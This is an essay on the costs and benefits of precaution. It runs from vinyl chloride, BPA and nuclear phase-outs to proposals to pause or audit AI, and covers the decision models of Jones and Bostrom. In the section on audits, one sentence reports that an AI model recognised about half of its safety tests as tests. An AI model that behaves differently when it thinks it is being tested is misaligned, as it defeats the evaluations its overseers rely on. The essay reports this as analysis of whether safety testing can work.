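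Even without a substitute, a factory can often keep using a chemical and stop it reaching people. Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. That year the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to one. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes an objection that any limit below 50 would be uneconomic. Companies complied by sealing leaks, improving ventilation and cleaning reactors by machine instead of by hand. OSHA's consultants had forecast a total cost of about $1 billion, and researchers at the Wharton School later put it at $228 million to $278 million.

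The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress until 1995, reviewed this and other OSHA rules. It found that OSHA was poor at judging what new technology could do, which is one reason cost forecasts tend to be too high. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), which collects industry's gloomy predictions, reports that a rule on cotton dust also cost far less than its opponents had said.

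Like a casebook of missed warnings, that collection is a biased sample, because it leaves out the forecasts that were too low. In 2000, the economist Winston Harrington and two colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. The total cost was lower than forecast for 14 rules and higher for only three. But forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high, at least for ordinary environmental and workplace rules. Some rules cost less in total because they removed less pollution than regulators expected.

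A substitute can also be harmful. After concern grew about bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics chemical that may disturb hormones, manufacturers began replacing it with its close relatives BPS and BPF. According to *Bisphenol S and F*, BPS went into receipts sold as "BPA-free paper". *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites a review of 32 studies in which, on average, BPF was 1.07 times as potent as BPA at mimicking oestrogen and BPS was 0.32 times as potent. An American study found BPS in 89% of urine samples. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* uses the term "regrettable substitution" for replacing a toxic chemical with an untested one that also turns out to be toxic.

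How much harm BPA or its relatives do at everyday doses remains unsettled, but if the warning about BPA is right, switching to its relatives gave people little protection. The harm from CFC substitutes is clearer. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, in many cases more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

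### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Other countries reconsidered nuclear power, and those that closed reactors replaced them mainly with fossil fuels, which kill people through air pollution even when power plants operate normally.

Germany took eight older reactors offline almost at once and decided by May to close all 17 by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data and machine learning to predict what each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap, and they put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported the death toll in *German nuclear phaseout is causing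 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

In the peer-reviewed version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. The range is wide partly because such totals depend on the monetary value economists assign to a death. In the working paper, the pollution cost works out to about $8 million per death.

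The estimate also depends on the claim that coal power in Germany would have fallen without the closures. Coal power actually stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while wind and solar grew quickly. A defender of the closures could argue that German politicians would have built less wind and solar if the plants had stayed open. That might reduce the cost, but it seems unlikely to eliminate it.

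Japan had stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Imported fuel to replace them cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of the economy's output, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared cities where prices rose a lot with cities where they rose less. It estimated that higher prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which have only 28% of the population. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people, and scientists projected about 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The paper concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

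The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), kept the finding that higher electricity prices increased deaths in cold weather, but its abstract no longer compares those deaths with deaths from the accident. That comparison is not very informative, because closing other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Economists should instead compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths the shutdown prevented by avoiding a possible second accident, although nobody can observe the number prevented.

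Some of the people who sat in cold rooms may have been responding to a government appeal, not trying to cut their bills. The Japanese government asked households and companies to save power, and *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* notes that people responded partly by limiting their air conditioning. But the government made the appeal mainly because the reactors were off, so the shutdown would still be a major cause of their going cold.

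### Medicines that arrived late

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, is the clearest case for a cautious regulator. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with malformations. The US largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to also prove that new drugs work.

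The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cost patients much more than it had saved them. However, part of the fall had other causes, since drug companies' research also became less productive in Britain, though less sharply.

In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, complained that Americans were waiting years for drugs that Europeans already had. He estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker for heart disease, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. He was right that beta-blockers in general could save lives. They prevent deaths after a heart attack, and American regulators did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay kept Americans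 from benefiting from other beta-blockers for several years, but it also protected them from practolol's side effects.

### Golden Rice

The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists produced a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999 by adding two genes that restart the process in the grain. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization data showing that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months.

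*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of delay. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that Indian farmers could have had Golden Rice from 2002 and would have adopted it gradually, and they used earlier estimates of its health benefits. On these assumptions, waiting would have seemed worthwhile to the Indian government only if it thought the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year. The delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade.

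Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist who studies rice farming in the Philippines, thinks Golden Rice wasn't ready. He points out in *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* (Washington University in St. Louis) that more than 14 years after breeders in the Philippines began work on it, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) reports on interviews with more than 115 farmers. Many families with vitamin A-deficient children had no rice land, and most commercial farmers would not plant the crop. Meanwhile, the Philippines had halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes.

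Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the rules themselves had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, so breeders chose one and crossed it slowly into local varieties instead of testing many at once. Wesseler and Zilberman also noted that vitamin A deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, regardless of what the Philippines had achieved.

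They have a point, but the figure is still best read as an upper limit. If better rules would have brought the rice to farmers in 2008, for example, the loss over the decade would be much smaller than 1.4 million, and smaller still if many farmers had refused to plant it.

The more recent delay is easier to blame on precaution. The Philippine government issued a permit for commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice (2024), the state institute that helped develop the rice. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, although food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the US had given the rice positive safety evaluations. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects.

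In the Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delaying protection. A Philippine court used it as a reason to stop a genetically modified rice, and told government agencies to submit proof of safety. That is much closer to the Wingspread rule. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision. According to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, regulators have approved another genetically modified rice for planting, over the objections of a farmers' network. Filipino judges and regulators evidently disagree about how much proof of safety a modified rice needs.

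### What changes for a general-purpose technology

Wardell could estimate the cost of the American delay because Europeans already had the drugs. If every country held back more capable AI, there would be no such comparison. If a patient died because nobody had discovered a drug, neither she nor her doctor would know that AI might have found it. People who suffer a harm can complain or sue, but people who miss a benefit rarely do, so politicians are likely to hear more about harms.

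AI also has no single substitute comparable to butane. A lawyer, a programmer and a radiologist use it for different things, and each would need a different substitute at a different cost. Any single figure for the cost of restricting AI is therefore a sum of thousands of guesses about these substitutes.

Britain's asbestos ban protected British builders whatever other countries did, but a country that alone stopped training larger AI models would pay the full cost and could still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere.

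Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the same problem among companies. If OpenAI pauses for a month, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI were doing all of its research by then, she thinks the lead could grow to several months. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A pause that all the leading companies observed would harm each of them much less, because none would fall behind the others.

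### Benefits that people claim for AI

The largest losses that people claim would come from delaying AI are in medicine. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Cancer alone kills nearly 10 million people a year, so if AI did lead to a cure, each year of delay might mean millions more deaths. That would be far greater than any loss from precaution in the historical record. But nobody has built such systems, and new treatments would still need trials in patients, which take years.

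Economic forecasts differ about as much. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise the world's annual output by 7% over ten years. In a 2025 paper, the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over a decade.

In November 2025 Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. From these estimates it inferred that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Two months later it allowed for tasks that Claude fails and cut the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. So large a cut is notable because Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in a high estimate.

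These forecasts allow a rough estimate of what delay would cost. Suppose the gain builds up evenly over ten years, and a rule postpones all of it by one year. Output would be lower by a tenth of the gain in each of the next ten years, which adds up to the full gain for one year. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that loss is $2.1 trillion using Goldman's percentage and $200 billion using Acemoglu's. Both figures are too high for a pause on new models alone, since people would keep finding uses for the existing ones.

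### Benefits that researchers have measured

Measured gains are smaller and more uneven. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents and reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced agents gained most, and the best hardly gained at all. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, published the same year, 4,867 programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though with a wide margin of error. But METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

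Much of this has yet to show up in whole firms or in pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found in 2025 that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours worked, ruling out an average effect larger than 1%. In a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, more than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, so a small effect now doesn't imply a small effect later.

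The best medical evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Researchers reported in 2025 that AI software helped radiologists find 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. In 2026 they reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

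Other medical results are more tentative. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors over nearly 40,000 visits, but their patients were not clearly more likely to get better. A drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a lung-scarring disease improved breathing in a 2025 trial with only 71 patients. In an experiment published in 2026, chatbots on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of test cases, but members of the public who consulted them named one in about a third of cases, no better than people without a chatbot.

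The Swedish software is a narrow system that reads scans, and the Nairobi clinics used an ordinary chatbot model already on the market. None of these measured medical benefits required a model more capable than today's. A pause on larger training runs would have put at risk only the benefits that have been claimed but not measured.

### What four restrictions would cost

| Restriction | What people would give up | Partial substitutes | What would raise the cost |
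|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing existing systems | All the measured benefits, at once | Human labour, older software | Workers who have lost the skill |
| Delaying larger training runs | Gains that need more capable models | Existing models, narrower systems | A long pause, or rivals who carry on |
| Requiring audits | Staff time, perhaps weeks of delay | Hardly needed | Tests that can't settle the question |
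| Restricting one use | That use | Other tools, or a person | Honest users who need the same ability |

Withdrawing existing systems would cost most, and the cost grows as people come to depend on them. In Poland, doctors found growths in the bowel in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced. After several months of using it, they found growths in only 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it suggests that people become less able to replace AI when they stop practising.

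Few people propose withdrawing existing AI systems. Rodriguez points out that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, everyone could still use today's ChatGPT or Claude. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their current models. He also says that some leading developers have one person or nobody working on healthcare. If so, a pause would delay less medical progress than the developers' speeches suggest, although a more capable general model could still help scientists elsewhere.

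Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the same conference that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for a rule on only the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. His claim becomes more plausible over time, because engineers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. Governments would then have to either lower the limit and monitor many more people, or let the rule lose its effect.

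Audits look cheap by comparison. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The estimate was for products such as software that sorts job applications, so it is a poor guide to costs for frontier models, for which delay would probably cost more than the paperwork.

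How long the delay lasts depends on whether a developer can prove what the auditor asks. Rodriguez favours safety checkpoints, where a company whose model shows a dangerous ability must prove that it can control the model before making it more powerful. A company that can do so loses little time. But she reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. If tests can't establish that a safe model is safe, a strict checkpoint becomes an indefinite pause. Food irradiation was similarly held up for years because the usual method could not supply the kind of proof required.

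Some restrictions on AI give up far more than others. Stopping chatbots from having romantic conversations with children sacrifices almost nothing. Making a model refuse all advanced hacking requests sacrifices much more, because the people who defend networks need the same skills. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described at the conference how his company had used AI to fight July's attack. A rule that took this ability away from everyone would have taken it from Hugging Face too.

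### What it costs to wait

Ignoring a warning also costs money if the warning is true, so the probability that it is true matters as much as the amounts involved. In 2008 engineers calculated for the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there. The company did not raise the sea wall or waterproof the backup generators before the 2011 tsunami. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of dismantling the plant, cleaning up and compensating people at 21.5 trillion yen, about the cost of seven years of the extra fuel.

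People who lived nearby suffered harm that had little to do with radiation. *Additional risk of diabetes exceeds the increased risk of cancer* finds that in two cities near the plant, the rise in diabetes after the disaster shortened residents' life expectancy by an average of about 15 days, compared with two and a half days for cancer from radiation.

The disaster also led to hurried decisions. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of Germany's reactors. In the spring of 2011, after some 250,000 people had joined protests, it reversed course, even though nothing had changed at the German plants. If a sea wall had prevented the meltdown in Japan, Germany would probably have kept its reactors longer and burned less coal.

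After a safety failure, people can lose trust in unrelated products too. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to admit that BSE had probably killed people. Farmers destroyed more than four million cattle, and the EU took ten years to fully lift its ban on British beef exports. The political scientist David Vogel thinks the episode helped turn Europeans against genetically modified food, which arrived in their shops at about the same time.

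Something similar may be starting with AI. Hendrycks once preferred narrow technical rules, but he says AI companies kept obstructing them, and he has concluded that "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He is an advocate, and his account of the obstruction is one-sided. But after a few more incidents like the one in July, the companies that resisted modest rules may face voters who are unwilling to exempt even AlphaFold from stricter ones.

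## Weighing acting too early against acting too late

To decide whether to take a precaution, a government needs some idea of how likely the harm is and how much of that harm the precaution would prevent, as well as what the precaution would cost.

If a warning has probability *p* of being true and the harm would be *H*, a measure that removes a fraction *r* of the risk prevents *p* × *r* × *H* of harm on average. The simplest rule is to act if that exceeds the measure's cost *C*, including forgone benefits.

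In an invented example, the harm would be 100 units, and a measure that removes a fifth of the risk costs 1 unit. The government should act if it thinks the warning has more than a 5% chance of being true, because 5% × 0.2 × 100 = 1. If the measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold rises to 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should therefore support the measure if it removes a fifth of the risk and oppose it if it removes a twentieth.

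Someone who opposes a measure on AI may accept the warning but expect the measure to remove less of the risk (a lower *r*) than its supporters do, though people arguing about AI often treat opposition as disbelief in the warning. If one country stops training larger models and the others carry on, it bears the full cost *C* for very little *r*. An audit may not remove much risk either, but it costs little. At a cost of 0.1, a measure that removes a twentieth of the risk is worth taking if *p* is above 2%.

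The rule has gaps. It counts a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, although most people will pay extra to avoid the big loss, which is why they buy insurance. It ignores who gains and who gets hurt. It also leaves out the option governments usually prefer, waiting to see what happens.

### Acting now or waiting for a signal

Suppose a measure would remove the whole risk at a cost of 3, while *H* is still 100 and *p* is 10%. Never acting means an average loss of 10, so acting now is much better. But the government could also wait and act only if a clear sign of danger appears. Let *s* be the probability that the sign comes in time if the danger is real.

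A government that waits pays nothing in the 90% of cases where the warning is false. In the other 10%, it either sees the sign and pays 3, or misses it and suffers 100. The average cost of waiting is

0.1 × [3*s* + 100(1 − *s*)] = 10(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s*

which is below 3 only if *s* is above about 72%.

The answer is 72% because, if *s* were any lower, the government would still want the measure after waiting and seeing no sign, so it would have gained nothing by waiting. Imagine 1,000 warnings like this one, of which 100 are true. If *s* is 72%, 72 of the true ones produce a sign. That leaves 28 true warnings among the 928 that produce no sign, or 3%, which is just enough to justify a measure that costs 3.

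The calculation assumes that warning signs are never false alarms, that the measure would work as well later as it does now, and that it is permanent once taken. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Waiting is cheaper only if *s* is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| The chance that the warning is true is 4%, not 10% | 26% |
| A fifth of false warnings also produce a sign | 78% |
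| Late action prevents only 80% of the harm | 91% |
| Late action prevents only 70% of the harm | Waiting is never cheaper |
| A one-year measure costs 1, and research that year settles the question | 91% |

The last row averages 1.2, which is 1 for the year plus another 2 in the one case in ten where the danger turns out to be real and the government makes the measure permanent. The biologists' pause of 1974 was roughly this kind of measure.

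For chatbots and teenagers, *s* is high because victims turn up in clinics and courts, but late action can't prevent the harm that builds up in the meantime. For loss of control, *s* is what people disagree about.

A government can also spend money to make waiting safer. Suppose *s* is 80% and late action would prevent 80% of the harm. Waiting then costs 3.84, so the government should act at once. If it could spend 0.2 on preparations that made late action fully effective, waiting would cost 2.44, including the preparations, and it should wait. Fist and Khan make a similar argument in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want the US to take "low-regret" steps now that would let it slow the automation of AI research later, and that would do little damage if the risk proves overblown.

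### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a new technology that raises productivity in many industries but may allow disastrous misuse. Society learns over time whether it does. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to their old technology.

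In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because years without a disaster make one seem less likely. If the damage from a disaster is large and proportional to how productive the technology is, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster growth also raises the benefits, but using the technology this year gains only one year's extra output, while an irreversible disaster does damage every year afterwards, and that damage grows with the technology. If the damage starts at 1 a year and people discount the future at 5% a year, the total damage is worth about 33 today when the technology grows by 2% a year, and 100 when it grows by 4%.

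Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

This result depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes. Gans (2024) points out that regulators may learn only from watching people use the technology. Delaying adoption then delays learning, so faster adoption can be better, especially if people can stop using the technology later. He also warns that uncertainty about the rules can discourage inventors, citing a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their liability.

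Gans's argument suits chatbots fairly well, provided somebody counts the harm. It doesn't suit a danger that people might not survive observing.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that does best under the worst-case learning process, and arrive at a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard cap on experiments. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning and arrives at a similarly blunt rule, a limit on how fast the technology may advance.

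### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to get richer. In his simplest model, using AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, far faster than any rich country has managed, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, keep the wealth it has gained, and face no further risk from AI.

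Each year of using AI multiplies income by about 1.1 and the chance of survival by 0.99. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's spending, a ratio Jones puts at about six. Society should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than this ratio. At the start, 10% ÷ 1% is 10, which is more than six, so society should use AI. As people get richer, an extra 10% matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises relative to spending. Society should stop when that ratio reaches 10.

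How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. Income would grow 55-fold, with about a one in three chance of human extinction along the way. Economists often assume instead that well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows. On one standard version of that assumption, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

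The yearly risk matters at least as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk falls to 5, below the threshold of six, and society shouldn't use the technology at all. Nobody can measure the yearly risk of extinction from AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives. This raises the extinction risk people would accept, because extra money loses its value to them much faster than extra years of life do. Suppose AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, and people discount the future by 1% a year. Their remaining life is then worth a third more to them, and they could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% even if they cared nothing about the extra wealth.

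The models are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* to ask whether a pause for safety research would be worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the table had none.

### When to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start this debate, has more recently made a case for not waiting long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would cure ageing. Everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If the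 choice is between launching it now and never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below 97%. The threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch (1 in 40 a year), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *k* the rate at which the risk falls. For people now alive, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, that is about 19%.

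*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies nearly the same logic to the survival of humanity rather than of the people alive today. Waiting then does much less harm, because deaths from old age don't end the species. It adds only the background risk of extinction from other causes, which Binder illustrates with 0.1% a year. Humanity should then wait until the risk from AI is about 1%.

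| Risk if launched today | Wait, for people now alive (Bostrom) | Wait, for the survival of humanity (Binder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

Both columns assume that the risk falls by 10% a year, so their results differ only because of whose interests count. Bostrom acknowledges this and notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

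In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full release. When he adds safety tests to the models, the best plan is for developers to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results decide.

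In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Even a sympathetic reader should be somewhat suspicious of the 97% figure, because it is based only on average life expectancy. By the same calculation, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% fourteen centuries each would also be acceptable. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less weight to extra years at the end of a very long life, and the optimal waits in those models are somewhat longer. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he says he wouldn't endorse considering only existing people as his final view, but thinks it could be one part of a better one.

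### Whether a pause would end

Katja Grace (2026), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks worries about over-regulating AI are badly out of proportion. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. In her view, a badly designed rule will often just slow AI down by accident, which is a similarly small harm. She also thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters say. She compares the opposite view to that of a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again.

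Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that the benefits can wait. They write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built such minds, and that the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do it properly.

Bostrom's figures show when the cost of delay is small. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Suppose a superintelligence would have saved all of them. A one-year pause then costs existing people more than it gains them unless it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 18% should want the pause. But 62 million deaths aren't minuscule, and if a particular pause wouldn't make AI any safer, they would be the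 main result. (The real cost would be lower, because new medicines take years to reach everyone.)

A stronger objection is that a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of a cold pool who decides to go in a minute from now, then decides the same thing when the minute is up. He suggests that if the people in charge of AI are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may also prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition between countries would probably prevent this, but a tightly enforced global ban would remove that competition.

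Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's assumptions, it would still be worse than no pause for people now alive if it had more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent, even ignoring the harm from the delay itself. This is because dying of old age is nearly as bad for them as dying in a catastrophe.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, says he is terrified of what democracies do when fear leads them to regulate something they don't understand, and that he worries more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence. Schlott reports the interview in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

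A restriction prompted by a false alarm can outlast the fear behind it by decades, although the evidence here comes from only four cases. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA after three years. Congress kept warning labels on saccharin for 23 years, until 2000. Japan began restarting its reactors in 2015, but most of them were still idle or closed a decade later, and Germany is demolishing its reactors. The recombinant DNA rules were probably the easiest to change because the body that wrote them could revise them without a new law.

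None of them lasted forever, as Grace points out, and she is probably right that humanity wouldn't give up AI for good. But while a fifty-year ban would only delay AI's benefits for humanity, most people over forty would die before it ended and never receive them. Much of this dispute is the disagreement in the table above about whose interests count.

### Tiny probabilities and unlimited harms

Critics of precaution often point out a weakness in the decision rule. If *H* has no upper limit, the rule can require action however small *p* is. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man is telling the truth. That still comes to 1,000 happy days on average, so under the rule Pascal should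 hand over the wallet.

Some arguments about extinction multiply a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of lives. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average, which would justify almost any expense.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who picture a vivid disaster tend to stop asking how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He also argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries risks. A ban on AI might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that stops the next pandemic, so the principle would forbid the ban as well as the AI.

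That second complaint defeats a rule that looks only at the harm from a technology. It does less damage to the decision rule here, which counts the harm from the precaution in *C*. Far-fetched disasters also tend to give reasons for opposite actions. If a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI kills everyone is a reason to stop, a similarly tiny chance that only AI could deflect a comet is a reason to hurry, and a government cannot tell which chance is larger.

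Most people who warn about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities, though. Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20% and Irving at about 50%. These numbers are guesses, but a guess of 10% is open to dispute in a way that a mugger's promise isn't. Even someone who thinks Hinton has only a 1% chance of being right should put the risk at 0.1 to 0.2%. Governments routinely deal with much smaller risks. Aircraft makers, for example, have to show that a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

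The problem is more serious with *r*. A single measure may remove only a very small part of a risk that is itself uncertain, and its supporters may then defend it by pointing to the size of *H*.

One reply is to limit *H* by counting only people alive today. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the lives of everyone in the US are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. The earlier estimates put the cost of delaying all of AI's economic gains by a year at $200 billion and $2.1 trillion. The delay would be worth that cost if it removed a one in 22,000 chance of killing every American on the lower estimate, or one in 2,100 on the higher. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the total risk would have to be about 0.1% or 1% to justify the delay. Those thresholds are low, but people could use evidence to argue about them, which they couldn't do with one in a quadrillion.

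This calculation is rough, because the $13 million figure comes from how much people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and the total is more than 20 times the wealth of all American households. But it doesn't depend on counting future generations, and many self-described sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 1%.

Another way out is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but this has odd results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a long series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome but makes the outcome enormously better. Giving up a thousandth of your chance for ten times the reward seems sensible every time, but after 7,000 such trades the chance is below 0.1%. A person has to refuse some trade however large the improvement, or accept a tiny chance of an enormous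 reward as Pascal did, or give up the idea that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers haven't agreed on which of these to accept.

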